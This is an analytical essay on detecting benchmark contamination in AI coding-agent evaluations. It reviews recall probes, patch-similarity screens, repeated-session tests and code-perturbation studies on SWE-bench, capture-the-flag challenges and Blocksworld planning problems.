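A successful run can sometimes be evidence of exposure. OpenAI first suspected contamination in GPT-5.2 because the model solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible. The hidden tests for these tasks required something the agent could not learn from the issue or the repository.

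In one of these tasks, from Django, the tests need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. An agent working only from the material it was given has little reason to add a parameter with that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2 and noted that the repository might predate the change. It decided to add the parameter because it expected the hidden tests to check new behaviour. It probably learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes rather than a copy of the benchmark, but the effect on the score is the same.

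The inference holds only if the agent could not look up the answer during the run. Luck is another possible explanation, since a capable model may guess some of the names the tests expect. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 successes left a trace as clear as the one for `edit_only`.

To find out how common such tests are, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another one fails.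 In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour the issue had not described. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem with a function, but its tests cover three, because the human programmer had fixed all three at once. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

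Leaked knowledge inflates a score much more when the tests are faulty. In the simple model of an inflated score, recall adds r(1 − g), where r is the share of tasks recalled and g is the success rate on the rest. If a model recalls 30% of the tasks, recall adds only 3 percentage points on fair tasks that it would solve 90% of the time anyway, but 28.5 points on faulty tasks that it would otherwise pass 5% of the time.

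The audit also implies a rough limit on how high an agent can score just by fixing the bugs described in the issues. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so on average it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered or guessed what the tests required. Unless OpenAI's reviewers were too pessimistic, about ten points of its score reflect something other than the ability to fix the described bugs.

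### Naming the faulty file without seeing the repository

An agent normally searches the repository to find the file it needs to change. A model that can name the file from the issue alone may have seen the fix before. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models by giving them only the project name and the issue text and asking for the path of one file to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

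The best model, o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For tasks from seven popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, the researchers report a top score of 53%, although their chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

Some paths are easier to guess than others. The Django issue names `ModelBackend.authenticate()` in its title, and a developer who knows Django well could say where that function is. Liang and colleagues ran two comparisons that address this objection. They removed the tasks whose issues contained file paths or import statements, and they collected 217 newer issues from the projects SWE-bench uses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models.

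| Source of tasks | o3: all | o3: no path in issue | Claude 4 Opus: all | Claude 4 Opus: no path in issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 73 | 66 |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 69 | 63 | 71 | 65 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 | 56 | 47 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 47 | 56 | 42 |

Paths in the issue text explain little of the gap. In both SWE-bench Verified and the outside projects, about a quarter of the issues contained paths, and o3's lead on SWE-bench Verified was slightly larger without them.

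With the easy cases removed, all ten models scored 16 to 24 points lower on newer issues from Django and the other SWE-bench projects than on SWE-bench Verified. Predictable file names don't explain this gap either, because if these projects just had clearer layouts, the models should do equally well on both sets of issues. Liang and colleagues infer that the models have a general bias towards the SWE-bench projects as well as knowledge of specific tasks. But on newer issues the models did about as well in those projects as in outside ones, which gives little support for a general bias.

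The gap could also arise because the newer issues are harder. Reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which might make the right file easier to find, but the models did nearly as well on SWE-bench tasks outside the screened set. The effect of the issues' age is more difficult to rule out. Projects move and add files over time, and a model's training data will include less about recent ones. A better control would use issues from the same projects and years that SWE-bench happened to leave out. On the present evidence, exposure is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but we can't tell how much.

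Naming the file is also only the first step of a repair. To test for knowledge of the code, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) in the answer that also appeared in the real function. Claude 4 Opus, which had the highest overlap, reached 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects.

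In a third experiment, models saw only the code before each change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures are hard to interpret because some changes are a single line that a good programmer could predict from the code above, and the researchers give no figures for newer or outside tasks.

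A model that can't name the file may still have memorised the fix but recall it only when shown the code. However, the probe takes only one short prompt per task.

### Comparing the agent's patch with the gold patch

An evaluator who can't question the model can still examine its output. If an agent's patch matches the gold patch in details that the task didn't specify, the model may have memorised them.

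Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, screened their own benchmark in this way. One of its parts consists of 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. For each successful run, they compared the set of lines the agent had added, A, with the set added by the gold patch, G, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of lines in both A and G) / (number of lines in either)

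A value of 1 means the two patches add the same lines. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked the agent to write tests, the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were about 0.1. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reciting solutions would produce a cluster of runs near 1, and that their results don't fit this pattern. But they publish only averages, and an average of 0.51 could come from runs that all score about 0.5 or from a mixture of exact copies and patches with nothing in common. An evaluator should publish the whole distribution, or at least the number of runs above 0.9.

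The Django task shows two other limits of the measure. The patch that GPT-5.2 recalled for OpenAI adds the same two lines as the gold patch, so it would score 1 even though it puts them in the wrong place. An agent that remembered the fix but wrote it as two separate checks, with different wording, could score 0. A low similarity therefore rules out little more than word-for-word copying.

High similarity can also occur without recall, because the issue may contain the fix. For *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 successful patches that GPT-4 had produced on SWE-bench, and found that in about a third of the tasks the solution was in the issue or its comments. SWE-bench normally shows the agent only the issue, so a solution in the comments wouldn't help, but one SymPy issue included the exact code. An evaluator therefore has to read what the agent was given before treating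 a match as recall.

According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic uses a Claude-based auditor to compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. The auditor looks for signs such as a distinctive comment that appears in both, and is instructed to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flags patches that repeat much of the gold patch's comments.

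Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. It excluded a task as suspect if either check flagged any attempt by any model. With the auditor's threshold at 0.7, this removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, and these leads shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic found that the lead stayed substantial across the full range of thresholds, although the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

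Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement from one model to the next. The evidence supports that conclusion fairly well, at least for memorisation that leaves traces in the patch. It is less useful for judging whether 93.9% accurately measures what Mythos Preview can do. When Anthropic put the suspect tasks back in, the older models' scores fell and Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

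Recall and problem-solving can also occur in the same run. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, but at the end produced the exact helper functions from the gold patch. Anyone comparing only the final patches would have classed this run as recall.

Raghavendra and colleagues write that Anthropic leaves suspect tasks out of its headline scores, but according to the Mythos Preview card, those scores include every task, and Anthropic removes the suspect ones only to check that its comparison between models still holds. Anthropic gave a similar assurance when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger ddxgz objected in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic published that model's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without naming the flagged tasks.

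Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports scores of 95% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. For the memorisation screen on these results, Anthropic refers readers to the Mythos Preview card, which covers only older models, so they can't tell how many of the new models' solutions the auditor would flag. A developer could settle this by publishing each new model's score with and without the suspect tasks, along with a list of those tasks.

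### Repeating the task in separate sessions

A model that recites a memorised patch should produce the same one every time, while a model that works out a fix should vary its answer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, in conversations with no shared history. The model saw only the issue text. Song set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most probable next token, but small differences in how the hardware runs the model still produce some variation.

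Song combined three measurements into a contamination score:

C = 0.5m + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − v)

Here m is the average similarity between the model's patches and the gold patch, d is how much the five patches differ from one another, and v is the standard deviation of the similarity to the gold patch. Song counts a score of 0.6 or more as contamination. For the last column of the table, Song separately applied the patches to the real repository and ran the tests.

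| Task | Reason for choosing it | m | d | C | Passed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspected recall | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| django-11099 | Suspected recall | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 5 |
| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspected recall | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0 |
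| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 |
| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0 |

The first row, the Django login task, shows strong evidence of recall. Without seeing the repository, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the gold patch five times out of five, with the two lines in the right place. It took about 4.5 seconds each time and gave no analysis first.

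The second row is less convincing. In OpenAI's audit, Gemini 3 Flash generated the text of this issue from memory. If that text is accurate, the issue includes the corrected code, and a model could write the same patch five times just by following the instructions.

Song reports that the score separates contaminated tasks from the others perfectly. However, Song decided which tasks were contaminated partly by looking at the results. One of the three original suspects, astropy-13236, scored low, and Song moved it to the uncontaminated group. Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted this task's deleted lines to OpenAI, so the newer model may know the old code without knowing the fix. Song moved astropy-7606 the other way because the model kept writing nearly the same patch, even though it did not resemble the gold patch. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online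 discussion. With the original labels, one suspect scored lower than two of the six other tasks.

Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern as memorisation. Song deliberately chose controls that most systems on public leaderboards fail to solve, whereas the two highest-scoring tasks need changes of only a few lines. Short, obvious answers vary little and require little analysis. The last column also fits this explanation, since the model passed both of those tasks every time and never passed any of the others.

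Nine tasks and one model are too few to separate the two explanations. A larger trial would need to match suspected tasks with new ones of similar difficulty and length, and test whether the model repeats itself more on the suspected ones. Even then, varied answers would not rule out exposure, because a model that has memorised only a parameter name such as `edit_only` can write different code around it in every session.

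## Change the surface of the tasks and run the agent again

A model can fail every recall probe and still have memorised a fix. An evaluator can instead test whether memory affects the score by changing how a task looks and running the agent again. For a coding task, the evaluator might rename files and functions or rewrite some of the code without changing what the program does. This removes the cues an agent relies on if it recognises the repository and remembers the fix, but an agent can still work out the fix from the code. If nothing else about the task has changed, the fall in the agent's score measures how much it relied on those cues.

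Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Renaming the commands in the household game perturbed the interface. The tests in this section change only the code the agent works on.

This method has worked where researchers knew which models had seen the benchmark. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers took models that answer questions about pictures and deliberately trained them on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. The contaminated models had inflated scores on the original questions and did worse on altered ones, while clean models' scores held steady. Outsiders don't know what a commercial agent has seen, so the method needs more safeguards there.

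### What has to stay the same

Suppose an evaluator disguises the Django login task, in which a function should return early if the username or password is missing. The same repair must still work in the disguised code, which the evaluator can confirm by running the reference solution. The evaluator must also make sure the bug is still there, because rewriting the function could easily add the missing check by accident, and the agent would then pass without doing anything.

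The agent must also be able to learn as much from the disguised version as from the original. If the evaluator renames `authenticate()` in the code, the issue has to use the new name too. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this condition. They routed imports through chains of extra files, placed decoys near the file that needed fixing and moved constants into separate data files. The programs behaved as before, but the average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can piece together information from many files, but it doesn't isolate memory, because an agent that had never seen the repository would also find these versions harder.

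Finally, the evaluator needs a control, which means making the same changes to tasks the model can't have seen. Almost any disguise makes the work a little harder. The part of the drop that suggests memory is

(drop on old tasks) − (drop on new tasks)

This subtraction works best when the agent starts with similar scores on both sets. If it solves few of the new tasks to begin with, its score on them can't fall much.

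### Four ways to disguise a repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built SchrodingerRepo, a tool intended to meet all of these conditions. They first looked for signs that models had already seen SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and gave the model the task's ID and the first few pieces. The model couldn't see the code, the tests or the gold patch. After each round, the experts checked its reply for details it hadn't been given, then revealed more of the issue or asked for something more concrete.

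For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The 65% figure may include good guesses, because the experts counted naming an affected file as recall. Liang and colleagues found that strong models could name an affected file for about half of the issues in projects outside SWE-bench. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with tasks too new for the models to know.

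SchrodingerRepo changes a task at four levels:

1. It rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases the text, another checks that nothing important is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. It renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions. The tool splits names into words and replaces each word consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
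3. It shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, wherever the order makes no difference to the program.
4. It has a language model rewrite the code around the bug so that it looks different but does the same thing, bug included.

Software between the agent and the repository does the renaming. It translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back, so the files on disk keep their original names. To save computing time, the tool shuffles and rewrites code only in files that the gold patch changes.

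Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's own tests on each shuffled or rewritten version and kept it only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. In the login task, for example, a test that counts database queries would still have to fail. Human reviewers also compared 100 random tasks per level with the originals. Tests can miss differences in behaviour, so these checks are good evidence, but not proof, that the task is the same.

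Chen and colleagues used three random seeds to make three versions of each task at every level and averaged the results, because a single version might happen to have unusually helpful or confusing names.

### What happened to the scores

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with all models running in the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
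|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop, Gemini's, comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it isn't comparable with the others. On the full benchmark, scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

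Renaming had the largest effect. On its own, it produced a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's total loss and all of DeepSeek's. Shuffling and rewriting had smaller effects, but they touched only a few files, while renaming covered the whole repository. Rewording the issue made almost no difference. The issue text could still be a useful cue, because a model may recognise a paraphrase as easily as the original.

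The agents also took more actions per task. The average rose from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek by type and found that 82% to 84% were for gathering information, by moving between folders, searching, reading and running small experiments, rather than for editing or testing.

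One Django task shows how this happens. Django automatically generates a method for displaying certain values, and the reported bug was that it overwrote versions programmers had written themselves. In the original repository, the agent searched Django's `models` folder for the pattern `get_..._display` and soon found the faulty line. In the disguised version, the pattern was `render_..._label` and the file was under `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. The agent listed folders, searched the source and the tests, and built a small example to confirm it had the right method. It submitted the same patch after 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised version.

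We can use the simple model of an inflated score, s = r + (1 − r)g, to estimate how much recall these drops imply. If the disguise removes all recall and nothing else, the new score is g, the true success rate, and the share of tasks recalled is

r = (s − g) / (1 − g)

This gives shares of 17% for GPT-5.4-mini, 13% for GPT-5.1 and 18% for DeepSeek. The true shares are higher if the agents still recognised some of the disguised tasks, and lower if the disguise also removed useful information.

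### Familiar names are also useful names

An agent could do worse after renaming even if it had never seen the repository. A reader can guess that `QuerySet` has to do with database queries, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites earlier research that describes names as "beacons" for people reading code.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise the code of a Minesweeper game. It recognised the game from code with the original names, but when these were replaced with uninformative ones, it described the code line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Replacing the names lowered the average rating of its summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 across a set of such programs, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 on short contest programs, where most variables already had names like `n`.

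Names help models find code as well as understand it. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for code search, every model did much worse without the original names, and random names did more harm than neutral ones. SchrodingerRepo's replacements should do less harm than random names, since they are real words and also appear in the issue, but they probably still make the task somewhat harder.

Le and colleagues also ran a test to distinguish memorisation from the effect of losing information. They asked models to predict a program's output after changing the input so that the correct answer differed from the one in the published benchmark. A model that is reciting will give the old answer, while one that has lost useful information could give any wrong answer. On the contest programs, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names that were hard to tell apart and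 twice with misleading names. The original names evidently triggered some memorised answers. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on these programs.

An evaluator could do the same with an agent by changing what the issue asks for. If the login issue asked for an error message and the hidden tests checked for it, an agent that still submitted the old two lines would probably be reproducing them from memory. This also tests planning better than a perturbation that preserves the solution, which can only show whether the agent's choices stay the same when they should.

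*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) suggests measuring how quickly performance falls as changes accumulate. It hypothesises that performance drops abruptly after small changes when it relies on memorised material, and declines gradually when it relies on general ability. It illustrates this with GPT-4o's attempts to continue a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC article as errors build up in the text. An evaluator could change a tenth of the names in a repository, then a third, then all of them. An early collapse would still be ambiguous if the first names changed were the most informative.

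Even if the whole drop came from memory, it might not be memory of the test tasks. A developer who has used Django for years knows where the code for models is and would also slow down if someone renamed everything. Whether that knowledge should count, as with a learned routine, depends on the claim being made about the agent.

If memory of specific tasks causes the drop, the drop should be larger on the tasks a model recalled than on the rest. Chen and colleagues could have checked this, because their experts had already graded each task for recall, but they don't report the comparison.

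### How far new tasks settle the matter

For their control, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of GitHub issues. All 110 were created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they ran on these tasks. The model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the four changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that SchrodingerRepo doesn't make tasks harder to solve.

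The control is too small to support that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would be about 4 percentage points, which is four or five tasks. Even if the agent had lost five tasks and gained none, the loss would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the disguise had no effect and each of those five results was equally likely to change in either direction, all five would still change in the same direction about 6% of the time.

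The effort figures are more informative. On the new tasks, the disguise raised the number of actions by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. But the agent failed most of the new tasks with or without the disguise, so the average mainly reflects failed runs. The projects may also be less well known than Django, in which case the agent had less project knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues found that effort rose more in old, widely used repositories. A better control would use several hundred new issues from the SWE-bench projects, and models that solve a good share of them.

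*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with more models. In each task, the model had to repair a single faulty Java function rather than a whole repository. The researchers made natural-looking changes to the code, such as replacing variable names with synonyms. On Defects4J, a collection of older bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4% and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 61.9%. On bugs from 2023, both models did slightly better after the changes.

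Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the newer results are based on only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini lost almost 9 points on the newer bugs. The training data for all three models also runs to about the end of the period the newer bugs came from, so it may include some of them.

Another problem is that De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. Some of those fixes were probably lucky, so the scores would have fallen somewhat on a second run even if the bugs had not been changed. An evaluator who selects tasks this way should run the originals again and use the new scores as the baseline.

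For four open models, De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable each original file was to the model, a rough sign that the model had trained on it. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, the drop tended to be larger for more predictable files, although the correlations were modest (0.17 to 0.40). In three of the four models, the drop grew again for the least predictable files. Memorisation doesn't explain this second increase, so results on unfamiliar code must be fragile for some other reason.

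Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, found further signs of such fragility in agents. They made random changes to 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, for example by renaming local variables, rewriting loops and adding code that never runs. File and class names stayed the same. They tested four models in two scaffolds, running each agent 20 times on every original task and once on each of its 20 variants. The repeats let them separate the effect of the changes from the variation between runs.

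Scores fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The average fall was larger on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified (1.88 points versus 1.25 in one scaffold, and 3.65 versus 1.65 in the other). If memorisation were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall on SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found less recall on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is rough because there were so few tasks, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop.

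The trajectories show some of the other causes. Mahmud and colleagues had planted unused code containing words from the issue, and in one run Claude Opus 4.5 searched for one of those words and the results misled it. In another, MiniMax M2.5 looked through the project's history, saw that the latest commit had added the strange code, and reverted it. An evaluator therefore has to hide the changes from version control. This is especially important if the changes affect only the files that need fixing, as SchrodingerRepo's shuffling and rewriting do, because a list of modified files would lead the agent straight to the bug.

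### Disguised capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must exploit a weakness in a program or system to obtain hidden text called the flag. Evaluators use these challenges to measure hacking ability, but many come from public competitions and may be in the training data. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) produced 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 Python challenges. In one challenge, a program encrypts the flag by shifting each letter according to its position in the message, and the agent must reverse the shift.

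The researchers renamed everything in the program, inserted loops, conditions or functions that have no effect, and added misleading comments. They also combined several of these changes. Half of the versions went through PyObfuscator, a program that encrypts text and compresses code. They ran each challenge's reference solution to confirm that the new versions were still solvable. Thirteen configurations of nine models then attempted every version five times, for a total of nearly 25,000 runs.

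| Change | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0 |
| Renaming | 97.3 |
| Misleading comments | 97.0 |
| Inserted conditions | 95.1 |
| Inserted functions | 94.3 |
| Inserted loops | 88.5 |
| All insertions and comments together | 64.0 |
| The same, with renaming | 55.7 |
| PyObfuscator alone | 28.4 |

Renaming had almost no effect here, although it was the most damaging change in SchrodingerRepo. The difference in program size is a likely reason. An agent can read all of a short program and follow its arithmetic whatever the names are, but in a large repository it needs names to decide where to look. This fits the extra exploration that Chen and colleagues observed.

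The result doesn't rule out memorisation. An agent might recognise a well-known cipher from its arithmetic alone, and the study had no control with new challenges. Honarvar and colleagues also chose challenges that strong models could already solve reliably. Three of these require little more than running the supplied program, so they don't test whether an agent understands the code.

The combined insertions were much more harmful than any single one, even though the researchers kept the total amount of added code about the same. The agents made 8,776 tool calls, almost twice the 4,440 they made on the originals, with many more text searches. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. The 64% is therefore the share that agents could solve within that limit, and might be higher with a larger one.

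Changes that resemble ordinary software development can lower an agent's success rate more than artificial ones. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested agents that look for security flaws, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Their average success rate fell from 32.8% to 26.9% under artificial changes like those in earlier studies, such as inserted junk code, and to 19.1% under the more realistic changes.

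### Reading success and effort together

A success rate depends on how many actions the agent is allowed. In the Django display task, the agent solved both versions under SchrodingerRepo's limit of 250 actions. With a limit of 100, the disguised version would have counted as a failure, although the agent's ability was the same.

An evaluator can avoid depending on a single action limit by plotting the share of tasks solved within 10 actions, 20 actions and so on, for both the original and disguised versions. This needs no extra runs, because the trajectories already record when each run ended. If the two curves meet at high limits, the familiar cues helped the agent finish in fewer actions, but it could manage without them. If a gap remains after the curves level off, the agent needed the cues to solve some of the tasks.

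The models in SchrodingerRepo seem to differ in this respect. DeepSeek more than doubled its actions and lost 8% of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%, although it averaged only 20 of its 250 permitted actions, so it usually stopped with a wrong patch long before the limit. DeepSeek averaged 100 actions, and some of its failures may have come from reaching the limit, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many.

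Average effort can also be misleading. Failed runs are often long, so a fall in success can raise the average even if successful runs are no longer than before. Mahmud and colleagues therefore compared effort on solved runs as well as on all runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of solved runs rose in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, by up to 23%, even where the success rate barely changed. But solved runs alone leave out the tasks that became too hard, where effort may have risen most. It is best to report both figures and to compare solved runs on the same tasks.

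Token counts are the right measure of cost, but they can overstate the extra work an agent does. Under SchrodingerRepo, GPT-5.4-mini's actions rose by 76% and its input tokens by 255%, partly because an agent typically rereads its growing record at every step. The number of actions is a better guide to how much more the agent had to find out.

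## Test planning directly on newly generated problems

When an agent does worse in a disguised repository, it may have lost the cue for a memorised fix, or it may have lost names that would help any programmer. Formal planning problems make these two causes easier to separate because the problem statement contains every rule the solver needs, so the names aren't needed to solve the problem. A program can also check the answer.

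### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld has been a standard test in planning research for decades. In it, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. Like any formal planning problem, it has a domain (the possible facts and actions), an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. An instance is a particular set of objects (here, blocks) with its initial state and goal. Researchers usually write domains and instances in a language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

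Blocksworld has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The last column gives the names used in Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Disguised name |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | attack |
| put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | succumb |
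| unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | feast |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty | overcome |

An example from Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, has a red block on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to reverse the stack, and a valid plan takes four steps:

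1. unstack red from blue
2. put down red
3. pick up blue
4. stack blue on red

A program checks a plan by starting from the initial state, confirming that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects, and then testing whether the final state meets the goal. If the plan began with "pick up blue", the checker would reject it immediately, because the red block is on top of the blue one. Most of the studies below use a checker called VAL.

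The checker accepts any plan that works, whereas some SWE-bench tests reject correct patches for not using a function name that the issue never mentions. A program can also generate as many new instances as an evaluator needs. Renaming is a cleaner test here too, because a classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, performs the same whatever the names are. However, these problems are less realistic, because the agent knows all the rules and nothing unexpected happens.

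### Mystery Blocksworld and the case against language models

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) started much of the argument about whether language models can plan. It contains about 26,000 prompts from Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. Besides writing plans, models have to do tasks such as predicting what a plan will do or replanning after an unexpected change. In one published example, GPT-4's plan passed the checker even though it took six steps and the reference plan took four. The extra steps came from moving a block that could have stayed in place.

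Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names. The plan above becomes "feast, succumb, attack, overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results for language models without special training in reasoning. The best solved 62.6% of 600 small problems under the usual names, but all of them solved less than 5% under the misleading ones.

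Kambhampati's research group concluded that these models were retrieving plans instead of making them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls this "approximate retrieval", meaning that a model rebuilds likely text word by word from what it has read, without looking up an exact copy. Changing the names in a problem makes retrieval harder but leaves the planning problem unchanged. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* therefore attributes the models' occasional successes to pattern matching, since a model that reasoned should still succeed after the names change. The group's position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), holds that language models cannot plan by themselves but can propose plans for a reliable checker to test.

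Some of the wrong answers also look like retrieval. According to *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model given the disguised domain tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions. These often formed an executable plan, but for a problem with different objects from those in the question. The household agent made a similar mistake when it kept typing "go to" after the game had renamed the command.

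The drop in accuracy when the names are disguised is good evidence that these models depended on familiar names. Words like "feast" might also confuse a person who can plan, but earlier models also failed when the new names were random strings, which are unfamiliar but not misleading. And when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised names back to the originals, it solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% under the usual names. A model that could translate the problem and then plan should have done better.

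It is weaker evidence about language models in general. The same study tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the problems with the usual names, 52.8% with the misleading names and 37.3% with fresh random strings. The random version also used a different prompt, which stated every rule in PDDL, so the change of names may not explain all of the second drop. The researchers accepted that o1 was a different kind of system, closer to an approximate reasoner, but found it unreliable. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used the usual names and needed at least 20 steps each.

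### Newer models on 360 fresh problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

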